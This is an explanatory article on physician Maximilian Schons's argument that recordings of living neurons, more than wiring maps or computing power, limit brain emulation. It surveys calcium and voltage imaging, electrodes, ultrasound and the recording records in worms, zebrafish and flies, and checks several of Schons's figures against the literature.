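# Maximilian Schons on neural activity recording as a constraint on brain emulation

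## What Schons argues and why an emulation needs recordings

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal activity at a chosen level of detail, not only its outward behaviour. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a technical roadmap for building one. Nobody has built a faithful emulation of any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons. Maximilian Schons, a physician who spent about a year surveying the field, argues that the main thing missing is biological data. Recordings of living neurons are the hardest data to get, and he argues that they will remain unobtainable for a whole mouse or human brain long after wiring maps become affordable.

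Schons has held senior posts in German medical research consortia and has worked as chief medical officer for life-science start-ups. He recounts on his project page for the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that he and Isaak Freeman set out to write an article on brain emulation in November 2024 and found that they lacked the basis for half their claims. The article became a 175-page report by Niccolò Zanichelli, Schons, Freeman, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov. A preprint appeared in October 2025 and the final version in January 2026. Schons led the project and was the sole author of two pieces for a wider public, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (October 2025) and the essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press, January 2026), which both make a case for funding the field. He owns the company that coordinated the report and administered its money, and Shiu holds equity in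 Eon Systems, a brain emulation start-up.

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own, usually as spikes, which are electrical pulses about a millisecond long. Neurons meet at synapses, where a spike in one cell makes the next cell more or less likely to spike, by an amount that differs from synapse to synapse. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers make connectomes from dead tissue. They typically cut the tissue into very thin slices, image the slices, and trace each cell from one slice to the next. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, a larval zebrafish about 100,000, a fruit fly 140,000, a mouse 70 million and a human 86 billion.

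### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, follow Sandberg and Bostrom in separating emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary can imitate that person's style and opinions well. But the diary contains far less information than the person's brain, so if a user asks about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory trace, or report that there was none.

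Schons still made the same distinction in May 2026. He told the Allen Institute, for *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, that large language models are in a sense brain simulators because they replicate some human behaviour, though with a different architecture.

The definition leaves the level of detail open, so the report also sets a minimum. In its final version, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a model counts as a minimal brain emulation if it covers approximately all neurons, follows an accurate connectome, distinguishes cell types, represents each neuron at least as a single spiking point, and runs on the timescale of spikes. A model that meets all these criteria is only a candidate, and its faithfulness has to be measured separately.

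The preprint also defined "whole brain", which researchers had used loosely, as 90% of an animal's neurons, and Schons applies the same threshold to recordings in his guide. The final version raises it to 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. No attempt to record every neuron individually has met either threshold. The closest have covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons.

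### What recordings are for

An emulation project must be able to record neural activity, map the brain's wiring (its connectome), and build a model from the two. In the model, each digital neuron is a set of equations with adjustable parameters, such as how quickly the cell recovers after a spike and how strongly each synapse acts on it. The connectome determines which equations feed into which, but not the values of most parameters.

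Modellers use recordings to set a model's unknown parameters, adjusting them until the digital neurons behave like the recorded ones. They also need recordings to test the finished model by comparing its activity with that of the real brain. A fair test requires data that the modellers did not use for fitting, so they must divide scarce hours of recording between the two uses. They cannot demand a perfect match, because a brain does not respond identically to the same stimulus twice. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested tolerating any deviation smaller than this natural variability, which only repeated recordings can measure.

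A fruit fly simulation that Shiu and others at UC Berkeley published in 2024 suggests that a model can get some way on wiring alone. They took the fly's connectome, gave each digital neuron simple rules for responding to excitatory and inhibitory input, fed a simulated sugar signal into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. The result matched recordings from real flies reasonably well for feeding and grooming, though the researchers still needed those recordings to check the model. Schons considers the simulation impressive but far from a virtual fly, because most of the model brain was silent during the test and it could not fly, learn or court.

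Recording alone, however good, can leave the parameters undetermined. Suppose a neuron receives input from two others, A and B, which always fire together, each at rate *x*. Its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, *w*<sub>A</sub>*x* + *w*<sub>B</sub>*x*, and an experimenter who records all three cells finds that it equals 5*x*. This shows only that the two weights add up to 5, so weights of 4 for A and 1 for B fit the data as well as 1 and 4, or 2.5 each. A longer or cleaner recording does not help, because A and B always fire together. The connectome shows that both cells connect to the neuron, but it may not show which connection is stronger. The experimenter can determine the weights by silencing B, since the output then falls to 4*x* if A's weight is 4 and to *x* if A's weight is 1.

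The wrong weights matter in new circumstances. Both models fit everything recorded so far, but their predictions differ the first time A fires without B. A modeller who picked the wrong one would have built a simulation, in the sense of the diary example, and no test using the original recordings would reveal the mistake.

Real neurons are easier than this in one respect. Two inputs will sometimes fire separately on their own, so an experimenter can tell them apart with enough passive recording. But a neuron may have thousands of inputs, and silencing one cell can change the activity of others through the rest of the network, so the experimenter has to keep monitoring them all. Schons estimates that a detailed digital neuron can have 50,000 or more free parameters, which at 50,000 each would give a fly about 7 billion, and notes that modellers often end up with several incompatible solutions.

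Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that passive recordings are often insufficient to fix a model's parameters uniquely. By the report's reasoning, even a passive recording of every neuron in a mouse might not be enough. They call for perturbation, which means switching chosen neurons on or off while measuring how others respond. This is easy to miss in Schons's popular writing, because the essay mentions perturbation in a footnote, as even better than plain recording, and the guide leaves it aside for reasons of scope, although its budget for an insect emulation includes 50 whole-brain recordings "with perturbations".

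### Data, not computing power

Schons argues that a lack of experimental data holds emulation back more than hardware or algorithms do. The team presents this as the key insight in its three-page summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. Schons uses the worm as an example. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, several times the worm's total, yet there is still no convincing digital worm. A fly-sized network of simple neurons runs on gaming hardware. A mouse-sized one would need about 20 graphics processors (GPUs) and a human-sized one about 20,000, and the GPUs would spend much of their time moving data.

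Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have run a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120 of natural speed. They had no human connectome, so they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution far coarser than a cell. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

These hardware figures assume simple neuron models, but nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation requires. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second, depending on the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimated only the computation needed to run a model. They left out fitting its parameters, which can itself be demanding, because they found no reliable basis for an estimate. Data probably limit emulation before hardware does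 in worms and flies, but for a human brain that depends on whether simple neuron models are detailed enough.

Schons expects the recording of neural activity to fall behind the mapping of wiring as brains get larger, mostly because dead tissue can be preserved. Technicians can slice a preserved brain, or swell it with a polymer to twenty times its size, and image it for years on many microscopes in parallel. To record activity, the experimenter has to keep the animal alive and preferably behaving, and record all its neurons at once.

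The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Mouse neurons are larger and more tangled, and having people check the computer's tracing still costs about $1,000 per neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that this checking would cost $7–21 billion for a whole mouse brain. Schons thinks new tracing software and tissue-labelling methods could greatly reduce the cost of a complete mouse map. He gives a figure of $100 million at the start of his essay and "the low hundreds of millions" later in it. Both figures depend on automated checking working at a scale where nobody has yet tried it.

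He doesn't expect a comparable drop for recording. The largest recordings in mice cover about one million of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons. Schons writes in the guide that, on current trends, recording a whole mouse brain is decades away and recording a whole human brain is centuries away, if it is possible at all.

### The forecasts

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish within three to eight years of January 2026, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, he thinks a first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these budgets and timelines optimistic. His error bars allow for ten times the cost, ten more years for the mouse, and 20 to 50 more years for the human, which puts the late end for a human emulation in the 2090s. The human emulation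 would be a generic brain assembled from many individuals' data, not a copy of a particular person. He bases the numbers on conversations with experts and on trendlines, and describes them partly as guesses.

Two of these forecasts are hard to reconcile with other things he says. The mouse forecast falls well before he expects anyone to record a whole mouse brain, so it assumes that researchers will learn to predict how neurons behave from their wiring, shape and molecules, a method he calls speculative. And by his own simple extrapolation, the first human connectome alone would cost about a hundred billion dollars, more than the tens of billions he estimates for the entire human emulation. His error bars are wide enough to cover the difference, but his central estimate must assume a further fall in costs that he does not specify.

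The forecast for small animals is the one that can be checked soonest. In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and looked for food beside a display of its brain activity, and people on social media took it for an uploaded fly. A rebuttal on the forum LessWrong was titled *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, and the brain-emulation group Carboncopies, in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, asked for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. Lifelike movement on a screen is outward behaviour, which cannot establish an emulation under the definition that Shiu, an Eon shareholder, had helped to write. Two months after the video, the Allen Institute, where Arkhipov works, was still forecasting three to eight years for emulations of the fly and the zebrafish.

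### Artificial intelligence as motive and as objection

Schons came to the subject through AI safety. He hoped that if developers could transfer thought and behaviour from human brains directly to AI models, the models might act more in line with human values. He writes that he is now less certain of this, given how fast AI is developing, and he puts more weight on using emulations as scientific tools, such as for trying experiments digitally before doing them in animals.

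His own dates justify the doubt, since they put a human emulation in the late 2040s. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, subtitled its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is runaway growth in AI ability, driven by AI systems that improve their successors. If the forecast is even roughly right, the emulation would come some twenty years too late to shape the explosion.

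Schons expects emulation to take until the 2040s even if AI soon outdoes human researchers. He thinks AI will bring extraordinary acceleration in places, but doubts that the gains will multiply along a pipeline with dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the work is handling tissue, at a pace set by chemistry and physics. It also requires hands-on skill that takes years to develop, expensive equipment and, for human tissue, ethical approval.

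Simple arithmetic supports Schons's argument, up to a point. If a project needs six years of lab work and four of computer work, AI that made the computer work instantaneous would still leave six years. A plan from late 2026 also fits his argument. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project, reported in November, to model the human brain. Even with the AI available then, scientists plan to spend five years collecting the data the model will learn from.

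None of this rules out a much faster path. The Stanford schedule is one team's plan, made with today's tools in mind. AI systems that outdid the best human experts would weaken Schons's point about hard-won skill, since they could plan experiments and guide less experienced researchers. They could not make animals mature or proteins fold faster, but they might reduce the number of experiments needed by designing better sensors or working out how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Schons's reply does not address that possibility, because it concerns only how long each experiment takes.

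For now, AI is helping with wiring maps more than with recordings. Tracing neurons through images is done on computers, and Google's PATHFINDER software has already sped up the checking of those traces about 84-fold on high-quality images. Recording from a living animal involves no comparable amount of clerical work to automate, so better AI may at first widen the gap between wiring maps and recordings.

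## How neurons are recorded and what limits each method

Ordinary brain scanners cannot supply the recordings an emulation needs. Functional MRI measures blood oxygen, which takes about ten seconds to rise and fall after neurons become active, and even a fine scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of cells in each cubic millimetre. Scalp electrodes respond quickly but combine the activity of millions of neurons. To measure single cells, experimenters have to open the skull and either film neurons that carry a fluorescent sensor or insert electrodes among them.

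### Calcium imaging

When a neuron spikes, calcium flows into it. Calcium imaging detects this with a protein, usually a variant of GCaMP, that changes shape when it binds calcium and then glows under laser light. Neurons don't make GCaMP naturally, so researchers either breed animals that carry the gene or inject a virus that delivers it, and wait days or weeks for the protein to build up. They then replace part of the skull with glass and film the neurons through it.

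The glow is much slower than the millisecond spike. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one version of the protein, GCaMP7f, takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak brightness and about 150 to lose half of it again, while the newer jGCaMP8f takes 2 to 7 milliseconds to rise and about 40 to fall. If a mouse neuron fires 50 times a second, its spikes come 20 milliseconds apart. In that time GCaMP7f loses only about 9% of its glow and jGCaMP8f about 29%. The flashes overlap, so the experimenter sees a bright cell but cannot count its spikes.

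The microscope slows recording further. It sweeps a laser from point to point, so the more neurons it covers, the less time it spends on each. A typical microscope scans a single layer of tissue 30 times a second, but completes only one to five scans a second when it steps through several depths. Less time per neuron also means less light from each, which makes the signal noisier.

Demas, Manley and colleagues (2021), in *High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution*, pushed this approach close to its limit. Their technique, light beads microscopy, splits each laser pulse into 30 and focuses each part at its own depth. The parts have to arrive almost seven billionths of a second apart, because GCaMP keeps glowing for about that long and the signals from successive points would otherwise overlap. This timing allows about 141 million measurements a second.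 The team spaced the points 5 micrometres apart, just close enough to pick out cell bodies, and recorded 1,065,289 neurons in a mouse 2.2 times a second for nine minutes.

All of those neurons lay within about 0.6 millimetres of the brain's surface. Brain tissue scatters light, so less light reaches deeper targets in focus. Ordinary fluorescence microscopy, in which a single photon excites the sensor, works to a depth of 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres. Two-photon microscopy reaches 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres. It uses infrared light, which scatters less, and the sensor glows only if two photons hit it almost simultaneously. That rarely happens outside the focus of the beam, so the experimenter knows where the glow came from even if the emitted light scatters on its way out. Three-photon microscopy reaches 1 to 1.3 millimetres, deep enough for the mouse hippocampus, but it is slower and heats the tissue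 more.

These gains are small because the loss of light is exponential. To keep the signal equally strong at depth *z*, the experimenter has to raise the laser power *P* according to

*P*(*z*) = *P*<sub>0</sub> *e*<sup>*z*/*ℓ*</sup>

where *P*<sub>0</sub> is the power needed at the surface and *ℓ* is the average distance light travels before it scatters, about 0.2 millimetres for the laser that Demas and colleagues used. The power needed is 20 times greater at 0.6 millimetres than at the surface, and about 150 times greater at 1 millimetre. The million-neuron recording took up to 450 milliwatts. The team examined the tissue afterwards and found no heat damage, which they credit partly to the large window and the wide area over which they spread the light.

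Calcium imaging allows long recordings if experimenters return to the same animal. The MICrONS consortium, a large American mapping project, recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex over 14 sessions of 80 minutes each. But the largest recordings require clamping the mouse's head in place, usually above a treadmill. In freely moving mice, one head-mounted microscope weighing under three grams films about 1,000 neurons at once. Cherkkil, Viavattine and colleagues (2026) raised the number to over 9,000 in *CortexCAM*, using four small microscopes that together cover much of the upper cortex.

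### Voltage imaging

A voltage sensor sits in the neuron's outer membrane, and its brightness follows the voltage across that membrane. It therefore responds to spikes and to the smaller voltage changes that make the cell more or less likely to fire. Some synthetic dyes respond in under a millisecond, while the genetically encoded proteins, which researchers can restrict to chosen cell types, mostly take 2 to 10 milliseconds.

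Voltage imaging is limited by a shortage of light. A calcium sensor can brighten more than tenfold, whereas a voltage sensor's brightness changes by only 2 to 50% for a swing of 100 millivolts, roughly the size of a spike. Voltage sensors also sit in the membrane, which holds far less sensor than the cell's interior. At hundreds of frames a second, the camera has only a few milliseconds to collect light for each frame.

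The number of photons recorded from a neuron varies by chance from frame to frame. If the average is *N*, the random variation is about √*N*, or a fraction 1/√*N* of the total. With 400 photons per frame, that is 5%, so a spike that changes the brightness by 5% is no larger than the noise. Making it three times larger than the noise takes nine times as many photons, or 3,600 per frame. A stronger laser can produce more photons, but strong light heats the tissue, destroys the sensor and injures the cells, so voltage imaging sessions usually last minutes, while calcium imaging can run for hours.

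In a 2024 experiment, Bai and colleagues followed over 300 spiking neurons in the mouse cortex at 400 frames a second for more than 20 minutes, which Zanichelli and colleagues cite as a recent advance. FlatMux, a newer microscope, films nearly 200 neurons at up to 2,000 frames a second and reaches 0.5 millimetres into the brain, according to Rockefeller University's *Novel tool gives researchers a better view of brain wiring*.

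FlatMux and light beads microscopy, both developed in Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory, take measurements at almost the same rate, about 150 million and 141 million a second respectively. The laboratory used light beads microscopy to record a million neurons about twice a second, and FlatMux to record 200 neurons fast enough to catch their spikes. Vaziri expects FlatMux to cover more cells as sensors improve, but whole-brain voltage imaging in a mammal would need sensors that are orders of magnitude brighter and longer-lasting.

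### Neuropixels and other electrodes

Electrodes measure voltage, so they avoid the problem of light. Neuropixels, the most common high-density probe in neuroscience, is a silicon needle thinner than a human hair. The original version has 960 recording sites, but the experimenter can read only 384 at a time. A later version has 5,120 sites on four needles and the same 384 channels for reading them. Each channel measures voltage tens of thousands of times a second, which is more than enough to catch a millisecond spike.

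Each recording site picks up every active neuron nearby, so software has to separate the mixed signals, a step called spike sorting. A spike shows up on several neighbouring sites at once, strongest on the closest, and each neuron leaves a slightly different pattern of sizes and shapes across them. The software groups similar patterns and treats each group as one cell. It can merge two similar neurons or split one in two, and it misses cells that rarely fire. An emulation project would also need to match each neuron to a cell in the connectome, which is hard even when the sorting is good because the recording gives only the neuron's approximate position along the needle.

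The International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that runs identical experiments in many laboratories, has produced the broadest map made with these probes. Mice turned a small wheel to show where a striped pattern had appeared on a screen. The version published in 2025 combines 699 probe insertions in 139 mice from 12 laboratories and covers 279 brain areas. Spike sorting produced 621,733 candidate neurons, and about 76,000 passed the consortium's quality checks, or about 110 per insertion. These neurons were recorded in many animals at different times. Experimenters who insert several probes in a single mouse record hundreds to a few thousand neurons at once.

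Adding more probes would not make it possible to record every neuron in a mouse brain. At 110 neurons per probe, that would take more than 600,000 probes. Each needle is about 70 by 24 micrometres in cross-section, so that many, inserted 4 millimetres deep, would take up roughly ten times the volume of the brain. If every candidate neuron were counted as real, about 80,000 probes would be enough, but they would still take up more space than the brain does.

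In people, electrodes are the main option, because calcium and voltage imaging generally depend on genetic engineering. Surgeons have used Neuropixels probes, usually for 10 to 20 minutes, on patients who were already having brain operations. In 2022 Paulk and colleagues reported recording over 200 neurons at once this way, or about one in every 400 million neurons in the human brain.

Recording a sample of neurons might be enough for an emulation if the activity of the other neurons largely followed from it. Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, tested something close to this by recording a million mouse neurons with light beads microscopy and counting the independent patterns in their activity. Sixteen patterns related to behaviour accounted for half of the variation, so a modest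 sample can capture much of it. But the number of further patterns kept growing as the researchers included more neurons, with no sign of levelling off, and most had no connection to anything the mouse was visibly doing or sensing. An emulation has to reproduce that activity too, and a small sample would miss much of it.

### The data rate

One way to compare these methods is to multiply the number of neurons recorded by the number of times per second each one is measured. Zanichelli and colleagues do this but cap the rate at 200 measurements a second, so that electrodes don't score highly just for sampling each spike many times.

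| Recording | Neurons | Samples per second (at most 200) | Data points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, calcium imaging | 1 million | 2 | 2 million |
| Mouse, electrodes | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 |
| Mouse, voltage imaging (Bai and colleagues) | 300 | 200 | 60,000 |
| Whole mouse brain (needed) | 70 million | 200 | 14 billion |
| Whole human brain (needed) | 86 billion | 200 | 17.2 trillion |

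To record a whole mouse brain, experimenters would have to measure 70 times as many neurons as in the best mouse recording, and measure them 100 times as often, which is a combined factor of 7,000. For a human brain, the factor is 8.6 million.

Schons writes in his essay that researchers can record a million cells "about 20 times per second", which would cut both factors by ten, but the correct rate is about 2 Hz. Zanichelli and colleagues give 2 Hz for the million-neuron recording by Manley and colleagues, and Demas and colleagues had measured 2.2 Hz with the same technique. The microscope could not have reached 20 Hz. Scanning an area of 5.4 by 6 millimetres at 30 depths, with points 5 micrometres apart, takes about 39 million measurements, so 20 scans a second would need almost 800 million, more than five times the microscope's maximum. Schons's own total, on the order of a million data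 points per second, also fits 2 Hz better. Elsewhere, the report by Zanichelli and colleagues gives 6–10 Hz for a million neurons, but that is the rate MICrONS achieved with far fewer cells.

The measure overstates the performance of calcium imaging. In the table, calcium imaging scores ten times higher than electrodes, but a neuron sampled twice a second might fire dozens of spikes between measurements. Even the target of 200 samples a second is modest, since it leaves five milliseconds between samples. The calculation also omits the chemical signals that alter how neurons respond. Researchers have working sensors for about 12 to 15 of these signals, while chemists have identified at least 500 peptides (small protein fragments, about half of them known signalling molecules) in the mouse brain.

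Schons says data rates for neural recording have risen about a thousandfold in 40 years. At that pace, recording a whole mouse brain would become possible in about 50 years and a whole human brain in about 90. Both dates are decades later than his central forecasts for the first mouse and human emulations.

### Why more engineering may not be enough

Some obstacles are ordinary engineering problems. Processing a million-neuron recording takes a terabyte of memory and 10 to 20 times as long as the recording itself, and larger computers would help. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording whole mammalian brains poses a different kind of problem, because living tissue scatters light and tolerates only so much heat, and anything put into a brain takes up space.

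The first of these limits is steep because the laser power needed grows exponentially with depth. If a mouse brain, about 450 cubic millimetres in volume, were a sphere, its centre would be almost 5 millimetres below the surface. With the laser that Demas and colleagues used, reaching the centre would take about 20 billion times the power needed at the surface. If a longer wavelength doubled the distance light travels before scattering, the factor would still be about 140,000. Imaging that needs one milliwatt at the surface would then need 140 watts at the centre, some 300 times the power the team delivered to its mouse.

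Speed also limits light beads microscopy. Even if the brain were perfectly clear, the microscope would take about eight seconds to scan all of it once. Scanning it 200 times a second would require about 1,600 of these microscopes working in parallel on one animal, and their combined light would heat the tissue. The review *Neurophotonic tools for microscopic measurements and manipulation* describes light beads microscopy as already limited only by how much light tissue can bear and by the nature of fluorescence. Better sensors could relax those limits, as could three-photon light, which Demas and colleagues suggest adding to reach below the cortex. Experimenters could also deliver light through implanted fibres, but these displace tissue just as electrodes do.

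This is a strong case against filming a whole mouse brain from outside or filling it with today's probes, but it doesn't rule out every conceivable sensor. The report is inconsistent about what future sensors could do. Its mouse chapter says no foreseeable technology will record all the neurons fast enough, with neural dust as a speculative exception, while its ultrasound section suggests that ultrasonic methods might one day record whole mouse brains at cellular resolution. The report calls such recordings permanently out of reach for humans.

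### Ultrasound, neural dust and transparent tissue

Sound travels through soft tissue much better than light does. To make neurons visible to ultrasound, researchers have engineered gas vesicles, air-filled protein shells that reflect sound. In 2023 Jin and colleagues reported versions that respond to calcium. These take 3.5 seconds to reach half their full signal, so they are even slower than fluorescent calcium sensors such as GCaMP, which miss spikes. Ultrasound imaging of gas vesicles has resolved details about 0.1 millimetres across, and a cube of mouse brain that wide contains roughly 150 neurons.

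Higher-frequency ultrasound would produce sharper images. Sound travels through tissue at about 1,540 metres a second, so its wavelength at 100 megahertz is 15 micrometres, about the size of a cell body. But tissue absorbs high frequencies more strongly, and a 100-megahertz wave loses about four times as many decibels per millimetre as a 25-megahertz one. Because decibels are logarithmic, the signal again fades exponentially with depth.

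Neural dust uses ultrasound differently. Each mote is a tiny implant that draws power from an ultrasound beam and alters the echo according to the electrical activity around it. In 2016 Seo and colleagues showed that this works in rat nerves and muscles. For use in the brain, engineers hope to shrink the motes to between 50 and 100 micrometres. A mouse brain could not hold one mote for each neuron, because 70 million cubes measuring 50 micrometres on each side would take up about 20 times its volume. If each mote could separate the spikes of 100 neurons, as a Neuropixels probe does with hundreds of channels, the motes would still fill about a fifth of the brain. Researchers would also have to place them without injuring the tissue and distinguish hundreds of thousands of echoes. Neural dust was still at an early stage when the report appeared in late 2025.

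A third approach is to make the tissue transparent. Much of the scattering happens because water and fat bend light differently. In 2024 Ou and colleagues rubbed a yellow food dye solution onto the skin of live mice. The dye made the water bend light more like fat does, and the skin became temporarily see-through. To work in a brain, the dye would have to be present throughout its depth at a high concentration without affecting how neurons fire. Zanichelli and colleagues call the method promising but still consider cellular imaging of the whole mouse brain physically infeasible. Later mouse instruments, such as CortexCAM, widen the view of the upper cortex but do not reach the deep brain.

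The same microscopes can record much more in a small, naturally transparent animal. *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* reports recordings from about a quarter of a young fish's brain neurons at 200 Hz, or about five million data points a second. That is more than double the rate of the million-neuron mouse recording. Hoffmann, Henninger and colleagues (2023), in *Blazed oblique plane microscopy reveals scale-invariant inference of brain-wide population activity*, also recorded individual neurons across the brain of an adult *Danionella*, a fish about a centimetre long that stays transparent all its life.

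## What has been recorded in the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly

In his essay, Schons writes that nobody has ever recorded all of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, mainly because the animal keeps moving. As it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into waves, circles and omega shapes that he says no current algorithm can follow. This is his reply to sceptics of brain emulation, who often doubt that anything bigger can be emulated because scientists published the worm's wiring map in 1986 and nobody has built a convincing digital worm since. He raises their objection at the start of his guide.

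### The missing digital worm

Digital worms exist, but they can't do much. OpenWorm, a community project begun in 2011, can make a simulated body crawl. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, simulates 136 neurons and steers a body in a zigzag towards a chemical. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its builders could check only five of their digital neurons against direct electrical recordings, and set the parameters of the rest by grouping cells with similar functions. Schons describes this kind of data shortage.

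The objection also overstates the importance of the 1986 map, which combines parts of three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. Later maps show that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age.

But Schons understates what researchers have recorded in freely moving worms. He writes that the best recordings capture about half the neurons in immobilised worms and less than a third in freely moving ones. Atanas, Kim and colleagues recorded an average of 143 of the worm's 302 neurons, or 47%, in 14 freely crawling animals (*Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, 2023). The report that Schons led cites this study and gives about 150 neurons, so the figure in his essay looks like a mistake.

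The study also shows that software can follow the head of a bending worm. The researchers bred worms whose neurons contain a fluorescent calcium sensor and a red fluorescent protein that doesn't respond to activity. One camera located the head 40 times a second, and a motor moved the microscope stage to keep it in view. A second camera filmed the head in 80 layers, completing 1.7 scans a second for 16 minutes. Software then found the neurons by their red glow and matched them from scan to scan, starting with pairs of scans in which the worm held a similar posture. In a test on worms in which only some neurons glowed green, the method followed the right cell in 99.7% of frames.

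The team recorded more than 60 worms. They added coloured labels to 40 of them to identify individual neurons, and across those 40 they recorded 78 of the 80 types of neuron in the head. Most of the neurons they missed lie further back along the body, outside the microscope's view. The best recordings of immobilised worms also cover only about half of the neurons, so movement can't be the only reason that nobody has recorded the whole animal.

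Schons's reply is weaker in another way. Each worm has almost the same set of neurons as any other, so researchers can combine many partial recordings into a nearly complete picture, as Atanas and colleagues did for the head. But they can't get the activity of all the neurons at the same moment this way, and they would need that to see how the whole network behaves.

Even a recording of every neuron would leave large gaps. Many worm neurons signal through gradual changes in voltage rather than spikes, and calcium imaging at 1.7 Hz tracks these changes only loosely. The worm also makes over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can alter how neurons respond, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them. Such signals may help explain why Atanas and colleagues found that about 30% of the neurons whose activity was related to behaviour changed that relationship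 during a 16-minute recording. A model fitted to the first half of the recording could be wrong about those neurons in the second half.

The lack of a worm emulation is therefore weak evidence that emulation is impossible, because nobody has had the data for a proper attempt. It is better evidence that collecting the data is slow, even for the smallest nervous system that researchers commonly study. This may be partly due to a lack of effort, since OpenWorm lists only about 125 contributors after more than a decade.

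### How much worm data would be enough?

In 2024, Simeon and colleagues pooled calcium recordings from 284 worms, some crawling, some held still and some asleep, and trained several kinds of neural network to predict each worm's activity from its recent past. They trained the networks on the first half of each recording and tested them on the second. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. For the type of network that improved most with extra data, each doubling of the data divided the prediction error by about 1.57. Extrapolating this trend gives an estimate that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

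The estimate can be reproduced by assuming that a forecast nine times as long needs an error nine times smaller. After *k* doublings of the data, the error has fallen by a factor of 1.57<sup>*k*</sup>, and

1.57<sup>*k*</sup> = 9 when *k* ≈ 4.9

Almost five doublings would multiply the data by about 30, from 284 worms to about 8,500. Recording that many would be laborious but possible. At 16 minutes each, it would take about 2,240 hours, or 280 eight-hour days on one microscope.

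The weak point is the assumption that the length of the forecast grows in proportion to its accuracy. In weather forecasting, small errors grow exponentially, and the same may be true of a nervous system. If the error doubles every ten steps, starting with an error nine times smaller adds only about 3.2 doublings, or 32 steps, so the forecast would reach about 52 steps instead of 180.

The trend may also flatten long before the dataset is 30 times larger. The networks receive no information about what the worm senses, so they cannot predict its response to food it is about to touch. Recording more worms would not supply that information or reveal the neurons that every recording misses. Even a network that predicted two full minutes would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because it would not reproduce the worm's wiring.

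### The larval zebrafish

Schons thinks the first successful emulation will most likely be of a zebrafish. His essay gives the record for single-neuron recording as 50% of an animal's neurons, a figure that refers to adult animals and comes from the worm. In zebrafish larvae, researchers have recorded about 80% of neurons.

The larva's main advantage is its transparency. At five days old its brain measures about 0.4 by 0.8 by 0.25 millimetres, and light can reach all of it, so experimenters can shine a thin sheet of laser light through the brain from the side and photograph the whole lit layer at once. This is much faster than sweeping a laser from point to point. The larva also takes in oxygen through its skin until it is about 15 days old, so experimenters can hold it in gel for hours, awake and unparalysed. However, pigment usually blocks the view after a week or two. An adult zebrafish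 has about 10 million neurons, a hundred times as many as the larva.

In 2013 Ahrens and colleagues used a light-sheet microscope to record about 80,000 of a larval zebrafish's 100,000 neurons roughly once a second. Most later, faster recordings have covered less of the brain. One later microscope recorded about 40,000 neurons 3.3 times a second, and another about 6,000 neurons almost 26 times a second. Multiplying the number of neurons by the recording rate gives about 80,000 measurements a second for the 2013 recording and 130,000 to 155,000 for the later two. Much of the gain in speed therefore came from recording fewer neurons.

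The fish can also see the laser, which interferes with experiments on vision. Infrared two-photon microscopes avoid this, but the best one in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey recorded 52,000 neurons at 1 Hz.

### ZAPBench

Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) released *ZAPBench*, a shared test for models that predict brain activity, based on a light-sheet recording of over 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish. They took the idea from fields such as weather forecasting, where common benchmarks have driven progress.

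The recording lasts two hours, with about one scan a second, and covers nine experimental conditions. The researchers held the fish's head still and showed it moving stripes, drifting dots, flashes of light and dark, and uneven lighting. Electrodes on its motor nerves picked up its attempts to swim, and the scene moved in response, so the fish experienced something like swimming through a virtual world.

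Models in the contest have to predict the activity that follows a given stretch of the recording. Modellers can train on 70% of the recording, drawn from eight of the conditions. They test the models on other stretches from those eight conditions and on the ninth, which is not used in training.

Most of the first entries to *ZAPBench* reduced each neuron to a single curve of brightness over time and predicted those curves. The benchmark's companion paper, *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025), presents a model that instead predicts the raw three-dimensional video, which preserves information about each neuron's position and surroundings.

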